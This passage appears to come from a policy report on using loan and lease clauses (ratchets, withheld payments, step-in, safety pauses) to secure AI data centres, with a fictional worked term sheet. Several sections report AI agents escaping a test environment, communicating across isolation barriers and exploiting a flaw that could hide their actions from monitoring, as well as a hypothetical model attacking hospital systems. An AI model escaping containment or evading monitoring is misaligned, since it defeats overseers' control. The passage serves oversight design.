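The mildest remedy is a margin ratchet. Banks have used it on a large scale in sustainability-linked loans, whose interest rates depend on whether the borrower meets environmental or social targets. Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *ESG Lending*, studied 1,831 of these loans, worth $989 billion, from 2016 to 2021. They compared the borrowers' environmental, social and governance ratings before and after the loan with those of similar companies.

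The borrowers did not improve. Those with publicly disclosed targets already had good ratings and kept them, while those that disclosed no measurable target, which received about 37 percent of the loans, got worse. Both groups paid substantial fees for the loans, which suggests that many wanted the label more than the discount. However, Kim and colleagues cite a study of European borrowers that did find an improvement.

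The weak results may be partly due to the small size of the ratchets. The rate on a loan to the packaging company Crown Holdings moved by 2.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for each step in the company's sustainability rating. Reorg (2023) put the total adjustment in European leveraged loans at about 7.5 to 10 basis points in either direction. On Larch's $500 million loan, 10 basis points is $500,000 a year. If the annual audit costs $2 million, Hillside would save money by skipping it and paying the higher rate. Even if Larch noticed every missed audit, the ratchet would have to exceed 40 basis points to make the audit cheaper than the higher rate.

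Easy targets are another weakness. *Are sustainability-linked loans designed to effectively incentivize corporate sustainability?* scored the targets in loans from 2017 to 2022 and found that only some created a credible incentive. The industry's *Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025) call for ambitious targets and outside verification, but lenders can ignore them. An AI developer could offer a target it already meets, such as training all its staff in password safety. The baseline inspection lets Larch check for this by comparing each proposed target with what Quill was doing before the loan.

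A clear target can still reward the wrong thing. *Do sustainable loans deliver?* (De Novellis, Perdichizzi and Stella, 2026) followed borrowers for three years after loans made between 2018 and 2022, and found that the 196 sustainability-linked loans in the sample had no significant effect on carbon emissions. Borrowers whose loans had measurable environmental targets had better environmental ratings than other sustainability-linked borrowers, but not lower emissions. Quill could similarly learn to score well on an audit without becoming harder to rob, so there is reason to change some of the tests each year.

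Emissions did fall after green loans, which pay for a particular environmental project. But the sample contained only 30 of these loans, and de Novellis and colleagues warn against treating the result as proof that the loans caused the fall. The result still gives mild support to lending for a specific piece of security work, such as a separate network for the model weights, and releasing the money once an inspector has seen it.

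A ratchet also gives the lender extra interest when the borrower fails to comply, so Larch would earn more if Hillside were careless, as long as nothing went badly wrong. The extra interest could instead go into a locked account that Hillside may use only for repairs.

### Withheld money and clawback

Withholding the next instalment is a stronger remedy, because a builder with wages to pay feels it within weeks. Development banks have long used it. From the 1980s, the World Bank lent to governments in stages on condition that they reformed their economies. Dollar and Svensson examined more than 200 of these programmes in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (2000). They found that success depended mainly on domestic politics, such as whether the government had been elected and how long it had held office. The number of conditions and the effort the bank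 put into supervision made little difference.

The World Bank often paid even when governments did not reform. The economist Paul Collier noted that Kenya had taken the bank's money for the same agricultural reform four times in 15 years and reversed the reform each time. The bank's staff were under pressure to lend. A public loan office with a target for new data centres could behave the same way, so its security reviewers should not answer to the officials responsible for meeting that target.

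The comparison with governments is limited, because Quill has no voters to persuade before it changes a password system, and an inspector can check the change in a day. But something similar to the finding about politics is probably true inside companies. If Quill's managers think the security duty is pointless, adding ten more conditions is unlikely to change their minds.

Private banks launched the Equator Principles in 2003 to manage environmental and social harm from large projects. An independent consultant reviews the riskiest projects, and the borrower promises in the loan agreement to follow a management plan and report on it. If the borrower breaks that promise, the bank works with it to fix the breach before turning to stronger remedies. Anyone designing security checks for a data centre could copy almost all of this process.

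It is much harder to tell whether the principles have made projects less harmful, because the loan files are confidential. Scholtens and Dam, in *Banking on the Equator* (2007), found that banks that had adopted them were larger and had better social policies than those that had not, but this is little evidence about the projects. The Dakota Access oil pipeline is a discouraging case. Most of the 17 banks that lent $2.5 billion for it had adopted the principles, yet the Standing Rock Sioux and their supporters protested for months that the developers had not properly consulted the tribe. The Dutch bank ING sold its $120 million share of the loan in 2017, but the pipeline still opened that year.

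ING gave up its vote among the lenders when it sold its loan. A bank worried about Quill's security would also lose its influence by selling, so a sale should not count as enforcing the loan's conditions. Protest is also a weaker check on a data centre than on a pipeline, because nobody outside the building can see that a server is badly protected.

A public funder can use clawback to recover money it has already paid out. The AI Now Institute would make clawback automatic and proportional to the breach. Repeated breaches would lead to repayment with interest and a ban on future support. If Hillside had received a $40 million grant in return for ten years of audits, missing one year's audits might cost it $4 million. A penalty of that size is easier to impose than the loss of a company's whole award, which was the risk under the CHIPS Act rule. The institute would also apply its limits to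 a parent company and all its subsidiaries together, so that a sponsor with a poor record could not avoid them by setting up a new special-purpose vehicle.

### Step-in

Under a step-in clause, the lender or a company it appoints can temporarily take over the borrower's role without ending the contracts. If Hillside stopped maintaining the locks and cooling, Larch could bring in another operator to run the building, collect the rent and make the repairs. Quill would keep working throughout. Hillside would pay the new operator out of the rent and get the building back after passing an audit.

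Few banks want to run a data centre, so the contract should name two or three acceptable operators. Quill and the power supplier must also agree in advance to deal with whichever one takes over. *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* found that lenders' experience of the industry mattered a great deal, which is another reason to choose an experienced operator.

Step-in creates its own security risk, because it brings strangers into the building at a moment of confusion. The new operator should control the doors, power and cooling but have no access to Quill's servers, so step-in cannot fix faults in Quill's own systems. For those faults, the lease could let Hillside appoint an independent security manager, at Quill's expense, who could order specific repairs.

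### Termination and the people who depend on the service

Suppose 300 clinics use one of Quill's models to summarise patients' records, and Quill refuses for a year to let the auditor in. Hillside ends the lease and cuts the power. By the next morning, the clinics have lost a tool their staff rely on, and some patients wait longer for treatment. The clinics and patients took no part in the breach and could not have discovered it, because the audit reports were confidential.

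A sudden shutdown can also create new security problems. Clinics in a hurry may copy patients' data to whichever service can take it that day, and Quill may move its weights to a less secure site. Quill knows that Larch and Hillside would hesitate to cause this, so the threat of a shutdown deters it less as more people depend on its service.

The contract can make the threat more believable by requiring that the machines that train new models be kept separate from those that serve users. If 60,000 of Quill's 100,000 chips are used for training and are in separate halls, Hillside can cut power to those halls without disrupting service to the clinics or other current customers. Quill would lose progress on its next model, a serious setback for a developer racing its competitors. The two groups of machines need separate power and network connections, so the engineer should check for these at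 the baseline inspection.

If Quill still refuses, the next stage could be a ban on taking new customers, followed by an orderly closure. Ninety days' notice would give the clinics time to choose another supplier and retrieve their data. Quill should pay for the move. It may be short of money by then, so Larch could require a deposit at signing to cover the cost.

The contract should allow an immediate stop when the running service is itself the danger. If one of Quill's models is breaking into hospitals' computers, a 90-day closure would protect the clinics while letting the model keep harming other innocent people. The stop should cover only the affected model if Quill can isolate it quickly, and the whole site if it cannot. Clinics and other essential users should keep a way of working without the model, because even a justified shutdown may come without warning.

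### Resolving a dispute

Quill may say the auditor made a mistake, and a court could take years to decide whether that is true. By then the fault would be repaired or irrelevant. The British construction industry has a faster method. Under a 1996 law, either party to most construction contracts can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days. Both sides must follow the decision at once, but they can challenge it later in court or arbitration.

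A technical expert chosen at signing could decide in the same way whether former employees still had access to the weights. Larch and Quill would each pay half the fee at first, and the loser would then repay the winner's half. Each finding should go to the expert only once, or Quill could postpone every repair by disputing the same finding again.

The contract also has to specify what happens during those 28 days. Temporary protections should stay in place, since they cost little compared with a theft. Any extra interest can go into an account that neither side controls, and Larch can hold back new instalments. Larch should not be able to take over the building or end a contract until the expert rules, except to stop an attack in progress. If the expert finds that Quill had complied, Larch should return the money with interest and pay for any delay it caused.

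## A worked set of loan and contract terms

The term sheet below is an illustration with fictional parties. No signed loan with terms like these is publicly known. Cedar, a federal loan office, lends $10 billion to Hillside, a compute provider that will build a one-gigawatt campus and own and run the servers. Quill, an AI developer, is the only tenant and takes all the capacity for ten years. Quill signs a capacity contract with Hillside and a short direct agreement with Cedar.

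A one-gigawatt campus would cost about $41 billion at the prices Van Nieuwerburgh gave for a smaller one. Cedar's loan pays for most of the buildings and power connections. Banks lend another $20 billion against the chips, and Hillside's owners supply $11 billion.

Once the campus is full, Quill pays $900 million a month whether or not it uses the machines. Hillside spends $100 million of that running the site, and owes the chip lenders $500 million and Cedar $54 million in interest. Its income after running costs is 1.44 times its debt payments, above the minimum of 1.35 that both loans require. It also keeps $1.8 billion in reserve, enough to run the site and pay the chip lenders for three months.

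### The six clauses

1. Security before payout. Cedar pays the loan in five instalments of $2 billion, one for each group of server halls. Before each payment, an engineer whom Cedar appoints checks the finished halls against a list of physical and network controls based on RAND's Security Level 3. Before the last payment, Quill's own controls must pass too.
2. Customers and workloads. Hillside identifies Quill and any outside company that uses more than 1,000 of Quill's chips. It records each one's chips, hours and power use every month.
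3. Incident notice. Hillside and Quill each tell Cedar within 24 hours if they detect a break-in, a theft of model weights or an unauthorised action by a model, or receive a credible complaint about one. They send a full account within 30 days.
4. Model evaluation. At least 30 days before Quill releases a model that it trained or will run at the campus, it gives Hillside a certificate from a listed evaluator that the model passed the agreed tests. Hillside must put this duty in the capacity contract and enforce it.
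5. Independent audit. Once a year, an auditor whom Cedar chooses inspects both companies' controls.
6. Safety pause. If Quill stops training for a documented safety reason, Quill may defer part of its fee and Hillside may defer its interest to Cedar. No lender may treat the lost income as a default.

| Clause | Trigger | Evidence | Time to cure | Remedy | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security before payout | Hillside requests an instalment | The engineer's signed checklist | Up to a year | Cedar withholds the instalment | Hillside, and Quill for the last instalment |
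| Customers and workloads | An unidentified user or a missing record | Company registers, bills and power readings | 15 business days | Hillside cuts off the user, or Cedar withholds money or raises the interest rate | Hillside and Quill |
| Incident notice | Detection or a credible complaint | Dated logs and messages | None for a late first notice | $5 million for each day late, up to $100 million | Whichever company knew |
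| Model evaluation | A planned release without a certificate | A certificate that identifies the exact model file | Until the release date | Hillside closes the training halls and Quill's fee continues | Quill, with Hillside bound to enforce |
| Independent audit | A failed test | The audit report, then a retest | 72 hours for temporary protection, 90 days for repair | Interest rises from 6.5 to 8 percent until the retest | Whichever company controls the fault, with Hillside paying Cedar |
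| Safety pause | Quill's notice or a regulator's order | An evaluator's confirmation and power readings | 90 days, or 180 with an extension | Deferred payments and suspended default tests | Cedar, the chip lenders, Hillside and Quill |

A gigawatt-scale site can take 24 to 36 months to build, according to Gradient Flow's *The AI Boom’s Hidden Payment Schedule*, so Cedar has two or three years in which it can withhold money.

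The incident clause needs to cover old incidents as well as new ones. The Straits Times reported that by late October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, after reviewing its models' past activity. After any serious incident, Quill should therefore search the previous six months of logs and report what it finds.

A drafter can borrow flow-down wording for the evaluation clause from the Department of Energy. An anti-kickback clause in the department's Oak Ridge request requires the tenant to include "the substance of this clause" in all subcontracts, including the sentence that imposes this requirement, so each subcontractor must pass the duty on in turn. The same request lets officials enter the property without any reduction in rent. Similar wording would stop Quill from claiming a discount for the auditor's visit.

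Free evaluations by government staff could break the rule against double benefit if Cedar lent under the Energy Department's Title 17 programme, because the rule covers federal "personnel" as well as money. The department looks at each project's facts, so Cedar should settle the question before it makes a conditional commitment.

### How the safety pause works

Quill's head of safety can declare a pause without asking the board, by issuing a notice that names the danger and the halls Quill is closing. A regulator's order to stop has the same effect. Neither Cedar nor Hillside can declare a pause, because Cedar belongs to a government that might want to punish a developer it dislikes, and Hillside might want the machines for another customer.

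The contract lists the dangers that qualify. One could be a model's escape from its test environment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that such an escape led OpenAI to pause frontier training in the summer of 2026. The parties name an independent evaluator and two substitutes at signing. The evaluator has 14 days to decide whether the danger is on the list and whether closing those halls reduces it. The evaluator does not decide who was at fault, because if Quill could lose relief over its own mistake, it would have a reason to hide the mistake and keep training.

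Quill pays its full fee for the first 14 days of a pause. After that, it may defer half the fee for the closed halls if the evaluator confirms the pause. If the evaluator rejects the pause, Quill gets no relief but has not broken the contract, so the head of safety can order a pause without waiting for the evaluator's decision. If none of the three evaluators is available in time, relief starts provisionally.

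The waiting period also means that short pauses bring no payment relief. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, The Tribune reported, so it would have ended before any relief began.

Relief ends when Quill restarts training or on day 90, whichever comes first. The evaluator can extend it once, to day 180, if Quill is following a credible repair plan. Quill can have no more than 180 days of relief in any three-year period. After day 180, Hillside may rent the closed halls to someone else and deduct the income from what Quill owes. Any construction milestones move back by the length of the pause.

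Before training restarts, Quill's evaluator has to verify the repairs. In OpenAI's tests, agents found ways to move between systems and communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. Outside reviewers separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The evaluator should therefore repeat the escape attempt and check that the monitoring system records every step.

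### Who pays for the pause

Quill pays all the deferred fees in 12 monthly instalments after the restart, with 9 percent interest. Hillside pays Cedar the deferred interest over the same year.

The chip lenders receive every payment on time. If $28 billion of chips lose a quarter of their value each year, they lose about $1.75 billion in three months, even if nobody uses them. Cedar's loan paid for buildings and power connections, which hold their value much longer, so Cedar loses less by waiting.

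The draft also has to cover money Quill has already paid. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that computing contracts may include prepayments as well as minimum spending. If Quill has prepaid for training time that expires in June, a three-month pause should move the expiry date to September.

### Keeping weak demand out

A lender has good reason to suspect that a pause might hide falling sales. In October 2026, soon after OpenAI's pauses, Mint's *AI spending vs returns* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion below what the company had signalled. A lender could not have told from the announcements alone whether the pauses were sincere, though the revenue gap does not show that they were insincere.

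The draft limits relief to machines that Quill was using. Hillside calculates Quill's average use of the closed halls over the previous 90 days. If that average is 40 percent, Quill can defer only 40 percent of the usual amount. Quill must also leave the halls idle, which Hillside can confirm from power readings, and must certify that it has not moved the paused work to another provider.

The halls that serve users do not qualify for any relief. A fall in customer demand would mostly empty those halls, so excluding them removes the easiest way to abuse the clause. But it also denies relief to a developer that has to withdraw a dangerous model already in use.

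The interest rate on the deferred fees also affects whether a false pause is worthwhile. If Quill could borrow from a bank at 8 percent but defer its fees at Cedar's 6.5 percent, a false pause would give it cheap credit. If the deferred fees carry 9 percent interest, a bank loan is cheaper. The higher rate will not deter a company that no bank will lend to, so the limits on use must still be the main deterrent.

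### Comparison with force majeure and payment holidays

A force majeure clause excuses a party that cannot perform because of an event outside its control. A safety pause would rarely qualify, because Quill chooses to stop and may have caused the danger. Even a government order to stop might not qualify. Terms.Law describes a dispute in which a supplier invokes force majeure and the customer replies that the clause lists earthquakes and wars but not regulators. Even if the clause applies, it may not excuse payment. OpenAI's business terms, as ConductAtlas records them, exclude payment obligations from force majeure relief.

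The closest real case is Project Jupiter, a 2.45-gigawatt campus in New Mexico where Oracle is the tenant and plans to serve OpenAI. In September 2026, Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the developer, a unit of the investment firm Blue Owl, over possible delays in getting power. An unnamed source in Reuters' *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data center project over power delays* said Oracle cannot end the lease and remains responsible for the debt costs. Oracle would pay the lower construction-stage rent for longer, and the higher rent would then run for its full planned period.

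| | Project Jupiter, according to press reports | The draft safety pause |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Delay in securing power, which was Oracle's own responsibility | A danger on an agreed list |
| Who decides | Oracle and the developer must agree | An independent evaluator |
| Longest deferral | Three years | 180 days |
| What the tenant still pays | Construction-stage rent and debt costs | The full fee for open halls and half the fee for closed ones |
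| Can the tenant leave? | No | No |

The three-year figure comes from The Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Mark (2026), in *$ORCL’s New Mexico Data Center Lease has “Hell-or-High-Water” Terms*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Oracle must pay rent whether or not the site has power. The two accounts are probably compatible, since Oracle would keep paying the lower rent during the delay.

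Oracle said the project remained on schedule, but a person familiar with the deal told Reuters' *Oracle, Blue Owl project delay sends ripples through AI financing, sources say* that it was running a year late. The draft terms avoid some of this uncertainty about delays by relying on an outside evaluator and power readings.

Oracle's notice did not trigger a default on the project's $18 billion construction loan, but the debt traded below 90 cents on the dollar. Lenders are particularly wary of tenants who can leave. Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* reports that a hedge fund refused a data-centre deal because the customer could back out after a three-month delay. The draft therefore gives Quill more time to pay but no right to leave.

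A payment holiday lets a borrower skip some payments and make them up later, usually with interest. Lenders often negotiate one only after the borrower is in trouble, and they can ask for a lot in return, as the Energy Department did when it took a stake in Lithium Americas. The draft sets the price of the holiday in advance, so Quill's head of safety knows the cost of stopping and does not have to bargain during an emergency.

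### Case one: a failed security audit

Suppose the third group of halls fails inspection during construction because a maintenance contractor can reach the building's network through an unmonitored connection. Cedar withholds $2 billion. The halls cannot open, so Hillside also loses the $180 million a month that Quill would have paid for them. Hillside therefore has a strong financial reason to repair the fault quickly.

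This pressure could become too strong if Quill could leave after a long delay. Lawyers told Bloomberg they had seen contracts that let computing customers leave after delays of 180 days or more. With such a term, Hillside could lose its only tenant over a failed inspection, and Cedar could be left with an empty campus. The capacity contract should give Hillside up to a year to pass, and Quill should not be able to leave over a fault in its own controls.

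Suppose the auditor finds the same fault in the fourth year, after Cedar has paid out everything. Hillside disconnects the contractor within 72 hours but takes 150 days to rebuild the network. From day 91, Cedar charges the higher rate, which costs Hillside $12.5 million a month, or about $25 million in total, paid into an account for repairs. The remedy works because Cedar loses nothing by using it, while Hillside saves money by finishing the rebuild sooner.

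The higher rate will not get the fault repaired if the repair means closing every group of halls for a month. If Quill does not have to pay for halls closed for repairs, Hillside would lose $900 million. Paying the higher rate for the remaining six years would cost the same, but Hillside could spread the payments over that time, so it would rather leave the fault in place. Cedar therefore needs a second remedy after 180 days, such as the right to appoint a manager who can order the repair. The manager could schedule the work for when Hillside next replaces its chips, as long as temporary protection stays in place until then.

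### Case two: a tenant that refuses evaluation

Quill announces a new model but will not let the evaluator test it, saying the test would expose its research. The evaluator offers to tell Hillside only whether the model passed, but Quill still refuses. On the release date, Hillside closes the training halls but keeps the machines that serve users running.

Quill keeps paying its full fee and loses time on its next model. If Quill had released the model without notice, Hillside could have closed the training halls immediately.

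The clause cannot recall the new model. Quill can run a copy at another provider, and the listed remedy does not stop Quill from using Hillside to serve the model to users. If the model is dangerous, Cedar needs a separate right to have Hillside stop running it.

Quill might also retaliate by paying nothing. Hillside's reserve would last three months if Cedar deferred its own interest. A technical expert could rule within 28 days, so Hillside could hold out until then. If Quill ignored the ruling and a court took a year to enforce it, Hillside would run out of money first. Few other companies could rent a one-gigawatt campus at short notice, and Quill would know that. A deposit from Quill, or a guarantee from a richer company, would give Hillside more time.

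### Case three: a three-month pause

One of Quill's unreleased models escapes its test environment. Quill closes the training halls, which hold 60 percent of its chips and account for $540 million of its monthly fee. The evaluator confirms the pause on day 12, and relief starts on day 15.

| Each month | Normally | During relief |
|---|---|---|
| Quill pays Hillside | $900 million | $630 million |
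| Hillside's running costs | $100 million | $100 million |
| Hillside pays the chip lenders | $500 million | $500 million |
| Hillside pays Cedar | $54 million | Deferred |
| Left for Hillside | $246 million | $30 million |

Over the 76 days of relief, Quill defers about $684 million in fees and Hillside defers about $135 million in interest. Quill's interest on the deferred fees comes to about $40 million, compared with about $35 million for a similar bank loan. If Quill had been using 40 percent of the training halls, it could have deferred only $274 million.

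The clause works here because Hillside can pay every bill that is still due. But its income after running costs is 0.96 times its normal debt payments, far below the required 1.35. Cedar has agreed to ignore this shortfall during the pause. If the chip lenders have not agreed to do the same, they can demand repayment of their $20 billion, and Cedar's agreement would achieve little. Their written consent must therefore be a condition precedent to Cedar's first instalment.

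Loans that package data-centre income for investors can have triggers besides income tests. ArentFox Schiff's list includes cash traps, which keep money from the owners, and early-amortisation events, which make the borrower repay ahead of schedule. A pause could set off either one without an official default.

A provider that rents its buildings needs its landlord's consent too. The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom* reports that CoreWeave rents data-centre space for 15 years or more and supplies customers for shorter periods. If Quill deferred its fees to a provider like that, the provider would still owe its landlord the full rent.

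The clause can also fail because of Quill's own finances. Quill still has to pay $630 million a month during the pause, and then about $957 million a month plus interest for a year. If customers leave in the meantime, it may default after the restart instead of during the pause. If the repair takes seven months, relief ends on day 180, before the work is finished, and Quill then has a strong reason to declare the model safe too soon. The parties could allow more time, but the chip lenders would probably want a larger reserve in return.

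### A checklist for judging someone else's draft

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Does the company that controls each risk sign the duty? | The building's owner promises to protect a tenant's models |
| Could two inspectors reach the same answer? | The standard is "adequate" or "appropriate" security |
| Can someone else prove when each deadline began? | The time runs from when the company decides that an incident occurred |
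| Does the flow-down clause repeat itself? | The duty stops at the first tenant |
| Can the lender afford to use the remedy? | Its only choice is to demand full repayment |
| Is breaking the promise more expensive than keeping it? | The penalty leaves out the cost of closing halls for repairs |
| Does the provider keep its income when it suspends a tenant? | Enforcing the rule makes the provider miss its own loan payments |
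| Have all the lenders accepted the pause clause? | One loan ignores lost income and another treats it as a default |
| Does any guarantee survive a delay, a tenant's default and a safety pause? | The guarantor can withdraw when the lender most needs the money |
| Who decides whether a pause is genuine? | The tenant decides alone, or nobody has named a substitute evaluator |
| Would a tenant with falling sales gain from declaring a pause? | Relief covers machines that were already idle |
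| Can anyone leave because of a safety delay? | A failed inspection starts the countdown to a right to terminate |
| Who outside the contract would a shutdown hurt? | The same switch controls training and services that people depend on |
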